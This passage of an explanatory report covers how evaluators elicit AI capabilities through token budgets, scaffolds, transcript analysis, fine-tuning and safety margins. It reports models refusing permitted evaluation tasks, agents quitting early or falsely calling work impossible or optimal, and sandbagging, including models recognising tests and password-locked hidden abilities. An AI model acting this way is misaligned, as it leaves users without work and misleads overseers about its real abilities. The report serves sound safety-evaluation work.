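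Irregular proposes choosing a token limit by calculating the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This figure usually falls as the limit increases, then rises once most of the extra tokens go to runs that will fail anyway. AISI suggests looking for the lowest point, but this can still miss abilities. Suppose 100 runs cost $300 at one limit and produce 10 successes, while 100 runs at a higher limit cost $1,000 and produce 25. The lower limit is cheaper per success, at $30 against $40, but it misses 15 of the 25 successes.

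### How a larger budget can reverse a ranking

A configuration that wins with a small budget may lose with a large one. Suppose a plain loop starts work immediately, while a second scaffold first spends many tokens on planning and then checks each step. Their scores might be:

| Token budget | Plain loop | Planning and checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 40 | 28 |
| 10 million | 48 | 48 |
| 100 million | 56 | 68 |

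A team that chose its default from runs with 1 million tokens would pick the plain loop. If it later raised the limit to 100 million without reconsidering the scaffold, it would have a transfer loss of 12 points. The results table therefore needs a separate entry for each budget. The team can't tell from runs that all stopped at 1 million tokens that the ranking will reverse.

Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, measured a case in which the best configuration depended on the budget. They gave four agents, including Codex and Claude Code, up to 100 million tokens for each of 14 open-ended problems, such as packing shapes tightly or speeding up a program. These problems have no final correct answer, so an agent can keep improving its score. The researchers used Elo ratings to compare the best solutions at different budgets. A lead of d points means winning with odds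 of 10^(d/400) to 1.

The ratings can be used to compare continuing a session with starting again. If one group has n independent attempts and another has m, each attempt is equally likely to be the best, so the odds that the best one is in the first group are n to m. The first group's rating is therefore 400 × log₁₀(n/m) points higher, which means that making ten times as many attempts adds 400 points. Several agents initially improved faster than this within a single session because they built on their earlier work. Their improvement slowed as the sessions grew longer, and eventually fresh attempts would have gained more.

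Liu and colleagues used the point where the two rates are equal to decide how to divide 100 million tokens among sessions on one packing problem. Three sessions beat one long session by 264 Elo points and ten short ones by 355, which means winning about 82 and 89 percent of comparisons. With a much smaller total, a single session would have been better because it would still have been in its fast phase. Dividing the budget also requires a way to identify the best result. Every submission to these problems is scored automatically, but many agent tasks have no such scoring.

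## How evaluators find capabilities that a default misses

After running a new model under the default configuration, an evaluator has a score and a log of every run. The logs often show why runs failed, which the score doesn't, and reading them takes far fewer resources than running the model again in another scaffold.

### What the run logs reveal

In October 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a study of its own evaluation transcripts, which record the task instructions, the model's comments and reasoning, its tool calls and the tools' output. AISI had run nine models on 71 private hacking challenges, with ten attempts per model at each challenge, which produced 6,390 transcripts. Two developers, A and B, had released the models between February 2024 and May 2025. All nine ran in a ReAct scaffold with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

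Many of the failures had little to do with hacking skill. The clearest case was a model that AISI calls B4. About 30 percent of its transcripts were around 800 messages long, and 95 percent of B4's messages in those transcripts were variations on "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 typically submitted this refusal as its answer, and it called the submission tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The long transcripts don't show whether B4 could have solved the tasks, because it didn't try to solve them.

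Other models gave up without refusing. After some initial work, B1, B2 and B3 declared the task impossible, asked for more information or gave instructions to a user who didn't exist. On a sample of ten unsolved tasks, statements like these appeared in 20 to 60 percent of their messages. These three models called a tool in fewer than 75 percent of their messages, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, a shorter account of the study, reports that two models fell below 50 percent. Whenever a message contained no tool call, the scaffold sent the model a reminder to continue. These reminders used up tokens and cluttered the record the model had to read.

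Transcripts can also show that a setting had no effect. AISI set reasoning to "high" for every reasoning model, but the two from developer A hardly used any reasoning.

Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, advise evaluators to rule out faults in the environment before they draw conclusions about the model. This table combines some of their warning signs with AISI's:

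| Cause of failure | Signs in the transcript | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tool calls | "Command not found", cut-off output, or the same failed call again and again | Repair the tool or parser and rerun |
| Refusal | An apology, a policy warning, or side activity that avoids the task | Change the prompt and rerun |
| Early stopping | A claim that the task is impossible, with much of the budget left | Have the model or a fresh copy continue |
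| Exhausted budget | The run hits its limit while the model is still making progress | Raise the limit and rerun |
| Lack of ability | The tools work and the model keeps trying, but it follows a wrong idea | See whether it still fails after the other repairs |

The last cause is the hardest to establish because evaluators infer it by ruling out the others. AISI didn't repair the faults and rerun the models, so nobody knows how many more tasks B4 would have solved. Excluding refused runs doesn't show how a model would perform without refusals either. If a model succeeds in 40 of 100 runs and refuses in 30, it succeeds in 57 percent of the runs it attempts. But its success rate without refusals could be anywhere from 40 to 70 percent, depending on whether it refused mostly hard tasks or easy ones.

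Nobody can read thousands of transcripts of 10,000 words each, so evaluators search them with software. On a set of hacking tasks, Dubois and colleagues first searched for keywords such as "sorry" and "dangerous", but this missed refusals phrased differently. They then had a language model sort each transcript into one of four groups, from no refusal to persistent refusal. Its labels matched a researcher's on 99 percent of 400 samples. During this check, they noticed that some models abandoned a task and blamed the challenge or the test environment, so they added this behavior to their definition of an indirect refusal. The wider definition may also include models that tried hard and got stuck, so evaluators still need to rerun the task to tell the two apart.

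One search method can miss what another finds. AISI's keyword search found refusals in 10 percent of model B5's transcripts and warnings about the developer's usage policy in 31 percent. But a language model that scanned only B5's messages on the ten unsolved tasks found hardly any refusals. An evaluator who had relied on that scan would have thought refusals weren't a problem for B5.

Dubois and colleagues suggest reading by hand the runs that ended near a limit, as well as runs from tasks with very different results across attempts and from easy tasks that the model failed even though it solved harder ones. They also suggest checking successes that took suspiciously few steps, because the model may have found a shortcut that makes the score too high.

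Some problems are not obvious from a transcript, as with Kimi K2.7's very low office-workflow scores in Codex and Pi. Evaluators therefore also have to change the configuration and compare the results.

### Fulcrum's experiment with agents that stop too soon

In June 2026, the research group Fulcrum tested several ways to keep an agent working productively. It used a family of tasks, introduced earlier in its *Inverse Rubric Optimization*, that require an agent to infer a hidden judge's preferences. The agent writes a prompt, a second model uses it to write poems, and the judge, also a language model, scores each poem by a rubric that the agent can't see. Each score uses one "label" from a fixed budget. The agent can test and revise its prompt until the labels run out, and its final prompt is then scored on new inputs.

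In most of the experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 was both the agent and the judge, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the poems. With a larger budget, the agents used more labels but a smaller share of what they had. Fulcrum tried to change this with a prompt and with several changes to the scaffold. The prompt told the agent that the task was learnable and gave general advice, such as to compare high-scoring and low-scoring examples. These are the scaffold changes, with the results for a budget of 10,000 labels:

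| Change | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Work harder" loop | The scaffold saves each submission and tells the agent to keep improving it | In 13 of 15 runs, the agent claimed that it had run out of improvements |
| Submission gate | The agent can't finish until it has spent 95 percent of its labels | The agent wasted labels by rescoring old prompts in large batches |
| Handoff | A fresh agent takes over, with the saved prompt, a summary and all earlier results | Among the highest scores |
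| Frequent compaction | The scaffold condenses the record every 40,000 tokens | Among the highest scores |

The prompt and handoff together roughly doubled the score at every budget. The loop and the gate made agents keep working or use labels, but didn't give them new ideas. Agents in the loop stopped using labels when, on average, more than half were left, and one called its submission optimal when its average score was about 4. Handoff and compaction both shorten the record, and Fulcrum suspects that a long record makes agents put in less effort. A fresh agent may also be less attached to its predecessor's conclusions.

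With a budget of 1,000 labels, agents with compaction or a version of handoff used about 2.4 times as many tokens as agents with only the prompt, although all of them used nearly all their labels. The agents with compaction or handoff improved at about the same rate per token as the others but ran for longer. Much of the benefit therefore came from extra computation that the default agent could have used but didn't.

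Telling the model that the task was learnable had a large effect by itself. When Fulcrum added this statement to the instructions for GPT-5.5, with a budget of 1,000 labels, the score rose from 0.133 to 0.412 on a normalised scale. But the statement both encourages the agent and informs it that a nearly perfect prompt exists, that such a prompt would score around 9, and that a score of 4 is far from the best. Without this information, an agent with a score of 4 can't tell whether the judge ever gives higher marks.

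The statement reveals nothing about the rubric, though, so GPT-5.5 still had to discover what the judge rewarded through its own experiments. The higher score therefore shows an ability that the default missed. The lower score is also meaningful, because it shows how well the model does when it isn't told whether more progress is possible. An evaluator can fairly tell the model that a solution exists when testing it for a hacking competition, where contestants know that every challenge has one. But a score obtained with the statement could exaggerate how useful the model would be to someone searching a program for unknown flaws, who doesn't know whether there are any.

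Fulcrum also tried a long, generic instruction to make a real effort, but it didn't help. This suggests that the information mattered more than the encouragement, but one failed prompt is weak evidence. A better test would compare the full statement with a version without the scores, and include some tasks on which high scores are impossible. If the statement makes agents waste their budgets on impossible tasks, it belongs only in evaluations where the real user would know that a solution exists.

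All five judges scored poems, so the same changes may help less with programming or hacking. Fulcrum also compared its methods on the same judges that it used for the final results, but a doubling is too large to be mainly the luck of picking the best of several methods. Fulcrum expects the findings to generalise, but presents them only as proof that such changes can have a large effect.

### Choosing a setting for each model from a small sample

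An evaluator who already has a list of candidate settings can run them all on a small sample, called a calibration set, and keep the one that works best for the model. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on the ability to tell whether a conversation comes from a test or from real use. This ability matters because a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it. The model reads a transcript and answers questions about it, for example whether its main purpose was to get something done or to measure a model. The transcript's score is the share of answers that point to a test.

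The main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Needham and colleagues had earlier selected five questions that worked well on GPT-4.1 and used them for every model. Li and colleagues instead chose up to five questions for each model from a list of 20. They picked the set with the highest AUROC on 20 percent of the transcripts, or about 130.

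Comparing all 21,699 such sets takes only about 2,600 answers, because the model answers each question about each calibration transcript and the comparisons are then calculated from those answers.

Li and colleagues tested the method on transcripts they hadn't used for calibration. The selected sets reached an AUROC of 0.91 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.90 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.82 for GPT-5.1. They did at least as well as the fixed set once they contained three or four questions. On GPT-5.4, the fixed set already scored about 0.82, and the selected questions did about the same. In a wider comparison of six models, choosing the questions separately for each model raised the AUROC by at most 0.08, and three of the models gained nothing.

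The fixed set was therefore adequate for half of these models, but nothing about the set showed in advance which ones. The search picked the same question for five of the six models, but on the sixth, GPT-5.4, that question did no better than guessing. A team that had tested only the other five would have had good reason to add it to the default.

The experiment covers only test recognition, where a model answers in moments. When each task takes an agent hours, running 20 candidates on 130 calibration tasks would take too long. Using fewer tasks makes the choice less reliable. If one scaffold has a true success rate of 60 percent and another 50 percent, and the evaluator runs each once on ten tasks, the worse scaffold will come out ahead about a quarter of the time. With 130 tasks, this happens about 5 percent of the time. When runs take this long, it is therefore better to compare three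 or four promising candidates on many tasks than 20 on a few.

### Asking other teams to try

A calibration sample only helps a team choose among settings it has already thought of. In *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, Petrov and Volkov (2025) of Palisade Research tried to get around this by having other teams compete to get the best performance from AI systems. They point out that some earlier evaluations had fallen far short of what AI systems could do. Meta had reported success rates of 5 and 24 percent on two kinds of software attack, and Google's Project Zero then reached 100 and 76 percent with simple changes to the agent.

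Their first contest lasted 48 hours in March 2025, with 20 challenges and a prize pool of $7,500. Six AI teams entered seven agents, and human teams attempted the same challenges. Palisade had set the difficulty so that React&Plan, an agent from its earlier research, would solve about half. React&Plan solved 14, but four of the other agents each solved 19. If Palisade had relied on React&Plan alone, it would have reported a 70 percent success rate instead of 95 percent.

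Spending more time on an agent didn't lead to a higher score. CAI, one of the teams with 19 solutions, had spent about 500 hours developing its scaffold, while another had spent 17 hours, mostly adjusting prompts. Palisade's second entry, which was ordinary Claude Code with a prompt for this kind of contest, also had 19. The challenges were probably too easy to show how much the extra work helped, since nobody could score much higher.

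A second contest later that month had 62 harder and more varied challenges, and the same approaches gave very different results:

| Agent | First contest, out of 20 | Second contest, out of 62 |
|---|---|---|
| CAI | 19 | 20 |
| Palisade's Claude Code | 19 | 5 |
| Palisade's React&Plan | 14 | 2 |

About two thirds of the new challenges required the agent to interact with another machine, which Palisade's setup couldn't do. This limitation can't explain the whole difference, because Claude Code also failed most of the roughly 20 challenges that didn't need another machine. But without CAI's entry, Palisade might have badly underestimated AI systems because of it.

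A contest of this kind compares complete systems, so an evaluator who wants to elicit one new model would have to give that model to every team and let them change only the prompt, tools and scaffold. The evaluator would also have to find enough teams. Palisade invited nine security start-ups to its first contest and none accepted, so only five outside teams took part. The evaluator should then rerun the winning agent on new challenges, to remove the effect of selecting the top scorer.

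Adding more people doesn't necessarily improve elicitation. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) studied contestants who used AI assistants in a live event and found that poor prompts and missing context often limited the results more than the model's reasoning did.

### Fine-tuning as a check on prompting

When no prompt brings out an ability, fine-tuning can help show whether the model lacks it or the search for prompts wasn't good enough. If a little training greatly improves a skill that normally takes much more data to learn, the model probably had most of the skill already.

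To compare elicitation methods, researchers need models with known abilities, so they train a model to hide something it can do. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes two kinds of these models. A password-locked model learns to answer correctly when the prompt contains a password and incorrectly when it doesn't. A circuit-broken model is a password-locked model trained further so that its internal activity also changes when the password is missing, which should make the ability harder to recover.

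Because the researchers know the password, they can measure how much of the hidden ability a method recovers:

share recovered = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score).

If a password-locked model scores 20 without its password and 70 with it, a new prompt that raises the score to 60 without the password has recovered 80 percent of the hidden ability. With an ordinary new model, the evaluator knows only the scores before and after the new prompt, so they can't calculate this percentage.

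In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) compared prompting, activation steering and fine-tuning on both kinds of model. Activation steering changes a model's internal signals while it runs, without retraining it. On multiple-choice questions, prompting brought out the hidden ability in both kinds of model, but steering didn't. On coding tasks, only fine-tuning worked on the circuit-broken model. The results may differ because a multiple-choice answer needs only one correct letter, while a program needs a long series of correct steps. Combining methods also seemed to help. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning whenever possible.

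*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) found that a few high-quality examples were often enough to unlock a model, even when they covered only part of the subject. When no such examples were available but someone could judge the model's answers, rewarding good answers through reinforcement learning often worked too, though less reliably.

Ordinary under-elicitation may look different from these artificial cases. Researchers who lock a model turn off an ability it otherwise has in full, using a single mechanism that a little training may be enough to undo. When a default setting falls short, the causes are usually scattered, such as a scaffold that lacks a tool or deletes the model's notes, or a model that gives up early. Fine-tuning won't restore deleted notes, but a simple prompt may work more often than it does on a circuit-broken model, because nobody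 has trained ordinary models to resist elicitation. Evaluators therefore can't use the success rates from these experiments to estimate how much they have missed in an ordinary model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports successes with training but warns that models that underperform on purpose may be harder to elicit than password-locked ones.

Many evaluators can't use fine-tuning because it requires the model's weights or a training service from the developer. For agents, it also requires examples of long, successful runs. Evaluators who can use it should keep the training examples separate from the scoring tasks and train a weaker model on the same examples as a control. If the weaker model improves just as much, the stronger model may have learned the skill from the examples instead of already having it.

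### A procedure for a new model

A team with about three weeks to test a new model could combine these methods as follows. It has 50 development tasks and 80 fresh tasks of the same kind, and will run each configuration four times on each task. The numbers are invented.

The team writes down three rules before it starts. It will try eight configurations and then stop. All except the unchanged default will have the same token limit. The team will choose the cheapest configuration to run among those within 3 points of the highest development score.

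The default, a ReAct scaffold, succeeds in 84 of 200 development runs, or 42 percent. The team reads 30 of the 116 failed runs, then uses a language model to sort all 116 by type of failure. The tested model refused the task in 14 runs, gave up with most of its budget left in 22, hit the token limit while still making progress in 18, and made broken tool calls in 6. The remaining 56 show no obvious fault.

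The team fixes the parser, explains in the prompt that the model has permission to do the task, and raises the token limit. It then reruns all 50 tasks, because rerunning only the failures would inflate the score. The repaired default scores 51 percent.

Next, the team tries the developer's native scaffold, a planner-based scaffold and the repaired default with handoff. The native scaffold does best, so the team spends its last three attempts on improving it:

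| Configuration | Development score |
|---|---|
| 1. Default | 42 |
| 2. Default with repairs | 51 |
| 3. Native scaffold | 57 |
| 4. Planner-based scaffold | 46 |
| 5. Repaired default with handoff | 55 |
| 6. Native scaffold, with a note that no user is present | 60 |
| 7. As 6, with a checklist before submission | 59 |
| 8. As 6, with handoff | 61 |

Three configurations score within 3 points of the top, not counting the plain native scaffold, which scores 57. The team chooses configuration 6 because it is the cheapest of the three.

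A fixed number of attempts is a better stopping rule here than waiting until the score levels off. With 200 runs, chance can easily move a score by 3 or 4 points, so two or three changes that fail to raise the score don't show that no further improvement is possible. Stopping as soon as the score looks satisfactory would be worse, since the team would tend to stop on a lucky result.

Finally, the team runs the default and configuration 6 on the 80 fresh tasks. The default scores 44 percent and configuration 6 scores 53. The gain has shrunk from 18 points to 9, as gains from tuning usually do on new tasks. If the difference between the two configurations varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 35 points, the 95 percent interval for the gain runs from about 1 to 17 points, so the new configuration is probably better, but the team can't say by how much.

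The team shouldn't now improve the prompt further on the 50 development tasks and score it again on the same 80 fresh tasks. Each new score would tell it something about those 80, and after a few rounds they would no longer be fresh. To continue, it needs new tasks for the next score. When the stakes are high enough, it could also fine-tune the model or offer a prize to outside teams, again with separate tasks for the final test.

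The whole procedure takes 2,240 runs, 1,600 of them on development tasks. The team should add all eight sets of development scores to its results table, including the planner-based scaffold's poor scores, because they are evidence about which default to use for the next model.

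## Which setting to report for comparisons and for safety decisions

The team in the last example has two scores for its new model on the 80 fresh tasks: 44 percent with the default configuration and 53 percent with the one it chose. Suppose an older model scored 48 percent with the same default, and nobody tuned a configuration for it. If the team publishes only the 44, the new model looks weaker than the old one. If it publishes only the 53, the new model looks stronger, but it had three weeks of tuning that the older model didn't get. For someone deciding whether the new model is safe to release, 44 percent is too low an estimate regardless of the older model's score, because a determined user could do the same tuning.

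### Equal conditions or best effort

When an evaluator runs every model in one configuration, with the same prompt, tools and budget, any difference in scores apart from chance comes from how the models respond to that setup. When each model has its own tuned setup, the difference also depends on who tuned it and for how long. A shared configuration takes little work, so a small organisation can test twenty models instead of three. If the configuration stays the same for two years, a rise in scores over that time can't come from better elicitation.

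Fixing the configuration in advance also stops people from searching for one that gives a better score. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (The Next Web) reports that Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy use the term "benchmaxxing" for rerunning an evaluation under different conditions until the number improves.

The best argument for tuning each model separately is that hardly anyone uses a model in an evaluator's plain setup. A company that pays for a coding model will run it in whatever scaffold works best, and an attacker will try several. Testing all models in the same setup can also leave one much further below its potential than another, which is how GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8 could swap ranks on VerifierBench when each moved to its native scaffold.

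These arguments don't really conflict, because a shared configuration shows which model does better under stated conditions, while a best-effort score estimates what one model can do for someone with certain resources.

### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by experimenting, and is scored on how many actions it needs compared with human testers. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, published two sets of results for GPT-6 Astra. The model's best score was 62.7 percent in the Standard harness and 99.9 percent in the Provider Adapter harness (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

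The two scaffolds differ in what the model can remember. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the official harness worked in July. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning (the text a model writes for itself before it acts), but the model could still see its past moves and some brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

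The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features a developer built for its own models. For Astra, it keeps the model's private reasoning between requests, in a form ARC Prize can't read. It also uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning.

Suppose a model works out on its 40th move that a certain button rotates a bridge. With the Provider Adapter, its reasoning remains available. In the Standard harness, the model has to write the rule in its notes or work it out again.

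ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard (nearest $1,000) | Cost, Provider Adapter (nearest $1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
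| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The two headline figures come from different effort levels, max and high. At the same effort level, the gap between the harnesses ranges from 36 points at max to about 80 at low. Higher spending can't explain this gap, since the Provider Adapter run cost less at every level. In the Standard harness, the low-effort score is oddly lower than the score with no reasoning. This may be chance, because ARC Prize uses a single run.

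ARC Prize treats the 62.7 percent from the Standard harness as the like-for-like figure because that harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface. It supplies all the information needed to solve each game and leaves the model to decide what to write down. ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions. The Provider Adapter harness shows how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it, which differ between developers.

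ARC Prize also chose a plain setup at launch because it wanted to measure the model's own intelligence, not that of people who build a system for one task, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. In a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent on a familiar game with a hand-built harness and 0 percent on an unfamiliar one. This result is a strong argument against scaffolds built with knowledge of particular games, but it doesn't apply to retained reasoning and compaction, which are general features that OpenAI also uses in ChatGPT and Codex.

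The Standard harness is also more practical for comparing models. Astra's scores with the Provider Adapter all lie between 96.7 and 99.9 percent, which leaves almost no room to show that another model is better.

### How a shared harness can favour one model

OpenAI trains its models to reason privately and to keep that reasoning throughout a conversation, so a harness that discards the reasoning removes something these models rely on. A model that had learned to put every important conclusion into visible notes would probably lose less in the same harness.

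OpenAI measured the effect on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, using the benchmark's public games. The score rose from 13.3 percent in the official harness to 38.3 percent with retained reasoning and compaction, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has a stake in this result, but ARC Prize's runs on Astra later showed an effect in the same direction.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a more specific complaint, that ARC Prize may have used an older interface for OpenAI's models that lacked features already available in Claude's interface. If so, the nominally shared setup gave the Claude models better tools for managing their memory.

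François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, replied that general settings are acceptable if every customer can use them and nobody developed them for ARC-AGI-3. He rejected harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark. He conceded that using different settings for different developers creates "a potential parity issue", but considered this acceptable if readers can clearly see the settings and the cost. The Decoder interpreted his reply as an admission that the original score had put OpenAI at a disadvantage.

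The claim that Sol beat Claude Opus 5, by 38.3 percent to 30.2, is a faulty comparison because the two models were tested with different harnesses, games and effort levels. Sol's score comes from the public set of games, and Opus 5's from the semi-private set that ARC Prize uses for its official leaderboard. Sol ran at max effort, while Opus 5 ran at high because a short testing window left time for only that setting, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

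That last difference also affects Astra's lead over Opus 5, which is 33 points if Astra's score comes from max effort but 25 points if both models run at high. Even the second comparison is approximate, since the two companies may mean different amounts of computation by "high".

After Astra's release, many people compared its 99.9 percent on the semi-private games with Sol's 7.8 percent. The Next Web, which had published the comparison, pointed out that Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. About 55 points of the 92-point difference are the gap between the two models in the Standard harness, and the other 37 are the gap between Astra's best scores in the two harnesses. The split would probably be different if the models were compared in the Provider Adapter instead, since Sol would also have gained from it.

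ARC Prize has said it will report results from both harnesses and label each result. But in late November 2026, its *Results* page listed 99.95 percent for GPT-6, 30.16 for Opus 5 and 7.78 for GPT-5.6 in a single column that didn't name the harness. The same column showed scores above 97 percent for several newer models, and a reader couldn't tell from the table how those scores compared with Astra's 62.7.

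### When elicitation can bound a risk

A safety decision requires an upper bound on what a model could do. A measured score is usually a lower bound, so using it as an upper bound requires an additional argument. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* explains this argument and where it can fail.

The evaluator first chooses a measure of harm, such as the number of backdoors a model inserts into a company's code each month. They then build test tasks that resemble the harmful work, elicit the best performance they can, and use the results to estimate the most harm the model could do in real use. Even after perfect elicitation, this estimate can be too low if the test tasks leave out something that makes the real job easier.

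A red team plays the part of the people who might misuse the model. If the team has at least as much skill and labour as they do and still can't get a dangerous result, they probably can't either. Redwood gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who are probably more numerous, and more skilled on average, than all the lone terrorists likely to try.

This comparison is valid only for a limited time, because better scaffolds and training methods will appear. The developer can repeat the test as methods improve, and restrict the model if the result changes, but only while the weights stay secure on its own servers. The developer can't take the weights back after releasing them publicly, and no red team can reproduce all the work that other people will do on the model in the following years.

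The other part is about the model, which may do worse in a test than in real use. It may be reluctant to do harmful tasks, or it may imitate how a human would work when another method would suit it better. It may also sandbag (underperform on purpose). Redwood describes two ways to argue that elicitation has dealt with these problems.

The first uses a helpful-only model, a version trained to follow instructions without refusing. The developer lists the ways the model might underperform, argues that this training removes most of them, and gives separate reasons why the rest are unlikely. Reluctance to do harm is probably easy to remove, because it will also show up in training if the training includes some dangerous tasks. But sandbagging on only a few strategically important tasks may never show up in training.

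The second way is to fine-tune the model on tasks similar to the dangerous one. This works under three assumptions:

- a model that underperforms on the test tasks also does so on the training tasks;
- the training gives worse marks to underperformance;
- these marks are enough to remove the behaviour.

Redwood gives an example of how the first assumption can fail. Suppose ten dangerous tasks are split at random into five for training and five for testing. If the model sandbags on only one of the ten, there is a 50 percent chance that this task ends up in the test set, where training can't correct the behaviour. The second assumption fails if human graders can't recognise the model's best work, or if human-written examples are worse than what the model can do. The third assumption can fail if there are too few examples. In reinforcement learning, the model may also avoid trying its best strategies,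 so training never rewards them.

When Redwood wrote this, it thought that models weren't yet capable of such targeted sandbagging, in which case prompting a helpful-only model would be enough. Evaluators have to recheck that assumption for each generation of models. In EvalDetectBench, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 were already good at telling test transcripts from real ones. That ability would help a model underperform only in tests, though the result doesn't show that either model sandbags.

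The evaluator needs the whole argument only when the result looks safe. If a model reaches the dangerous level in the evaluator's default setting, and an attacker could build the same setup, that result is enough to establish the danger. The default setting is therefore a reasonable first test for a safety decision, but a low score in it isn't enough to conclude that the model is safe.

### Adding a safety margin

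Even careful elicitation leaves a gap, and other people may find improvements after the evaluator has finished. METR's 2024 guidance on testing for dangerous capabilities therefore recommends a safety margin, an allowance added to the measured score before anyone compares it with the threshold. The model passes only if

measured score + margin < threshold.

Suppose a developer has decided that a model needs stronger safeguards if it can solve 60 percent of a set of hacking tasks. After several weeks of elicitation, the model solves 42 percent. To decide how much to add to that score as a safety margin, the developer might look at METR's experiment on GPT-4, in which OpenAI's post-training added 26 points and METR's later improvements to the agent added 8. The model would need the safeguards with a margin of 26 points, which brings its score to 68 percent, but not with a margin of 8, which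 brings it to 50 percent.

The larger margin is more appropriate if the 42 percent comes from a model that has had little post-training. If the developer has already trained the model thoroughly for this kind of work, the smaller margin may be enough. However, one experiment on GPT-4 is weak evidence for either margin. A record of how much other teams later improved on the developer's scores for past models would be a better basis. The developer should choose a margin close to the largest improvement in that record, because an average margin would be too small for many of the models.

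A safety margin shouldn't replace elicitation that the evaluator could easily do. For instance, the UK AI Security Institute's estimate of the frontier time horizon for hacking tasks was only about 2 hours with its small token budget. An evaluator who tripled that as a precaution would get 6 hours, less than half of the 14 hours the Institute found with the larger budget.

### What developers and the EU require

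Official rules mostly ask evaluators to elicit as much capability as they can. Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to help show that they comply with the AI Act. For the most advanced models, the code requires state-of-the-art elicitation that reduces the risk of missing capabilities or being deceived by the model. The methods it mentions include fine-tuning, prompting, scaffolding, tools and extra computation at run time. Evaluators must at least match the elicitation skill of potential misusers, and the setup must match the model's expected use. The code also requires a safety margin, partly because elicitation may be inadequate.

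Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, tests should similarly approximate everything that the attacker in OpenAI's threat model could get out of the model. OpenAI therefore uses the most capable system settings, a version of the model that rarely refuses, and the best available scaffolds. Anthropic's 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy, since replaced, also called for tests on models without safety training, and for evaluators to consider the scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could use.

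Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework is less specific and calls for "appropriate scaffolding and other augmentations". Its alert thresholds partly compensate for this. They are meant to give a warning before a model reaches a dangerous level, so they work somewhat like a safety margin.

All four documents leave the developer considerable freedom to decide how much elicitation is enough, so two companies could follow similar rules and still put very different amounts of work into their tests. Developers also revise these frameworks often, so a developer that publishes a safety decision should name the version it relied on.

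### What published papers leave out

Academic papers often omit even basic settings. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) found 18,574 papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that evaluate language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. In the September 2026 version of the audit, only 18.4 percent of the papers available in full gave the date of the evaluation. Among those that tested reasoning models, 21.2 percent stated whether reasoning was on or off. In abstracts, the figure was 2.2 percent.

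The reasoning setting can change a model's score. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 35.2 percent with no reasoning and 62.7 percent at max, so a reader who knew only the model and the harness could misjudge its score by more than 27 points.

The audit also found that many papers test models well behind the frontier. Gringras and Salahshoor measured the gap with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks on one scale. The median paper tested a model 10.45 points below the best public model of the time, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap to the best public model grew by about 4 points a year. Some of the tested models were old, and others were cheaper versions, such as GPT-4o mini when GPT-4o was available.

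The median gap was only 3.52 points in the 746 papers that gave an evaluation date and tested a model with an index score. Estimated dates in the other papers may explain part of the larger figure, although researchers who record their dates may also be more likely to test recent models.

The index gap depends only on which model a paper tested, so it doesn't measure how much performance the paper lost through poor elicitation. Testing a newer model would reduce the gap, but the results can still be impossible to interpret if the paper leaves out the configuration. A paper that names its model and describes the configuration can be clear even if the model is old.

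Readers often can't see either problem, because an estimated 52.5 percent of abstracts state their conclusions about "AI" in general. Someone who reads that AI fails at medical diagnosis may not learn that the study tested a small model without reasoning or tools.

Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate how small shortfalls could compound. If nine separate choices each preserve 90 percent of a model's performance, only 0.9⁹, or about 39 percent, remains. They acknowledge that real settings interact and can compensate for one another, and that some of the losses they estimate from published scores also involve a change of model. The calculation therefore cannot be used to correct an actual score. The audit also does not show that any particular paper would have reached a different conclusion with a better setup.

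### What to state with a score

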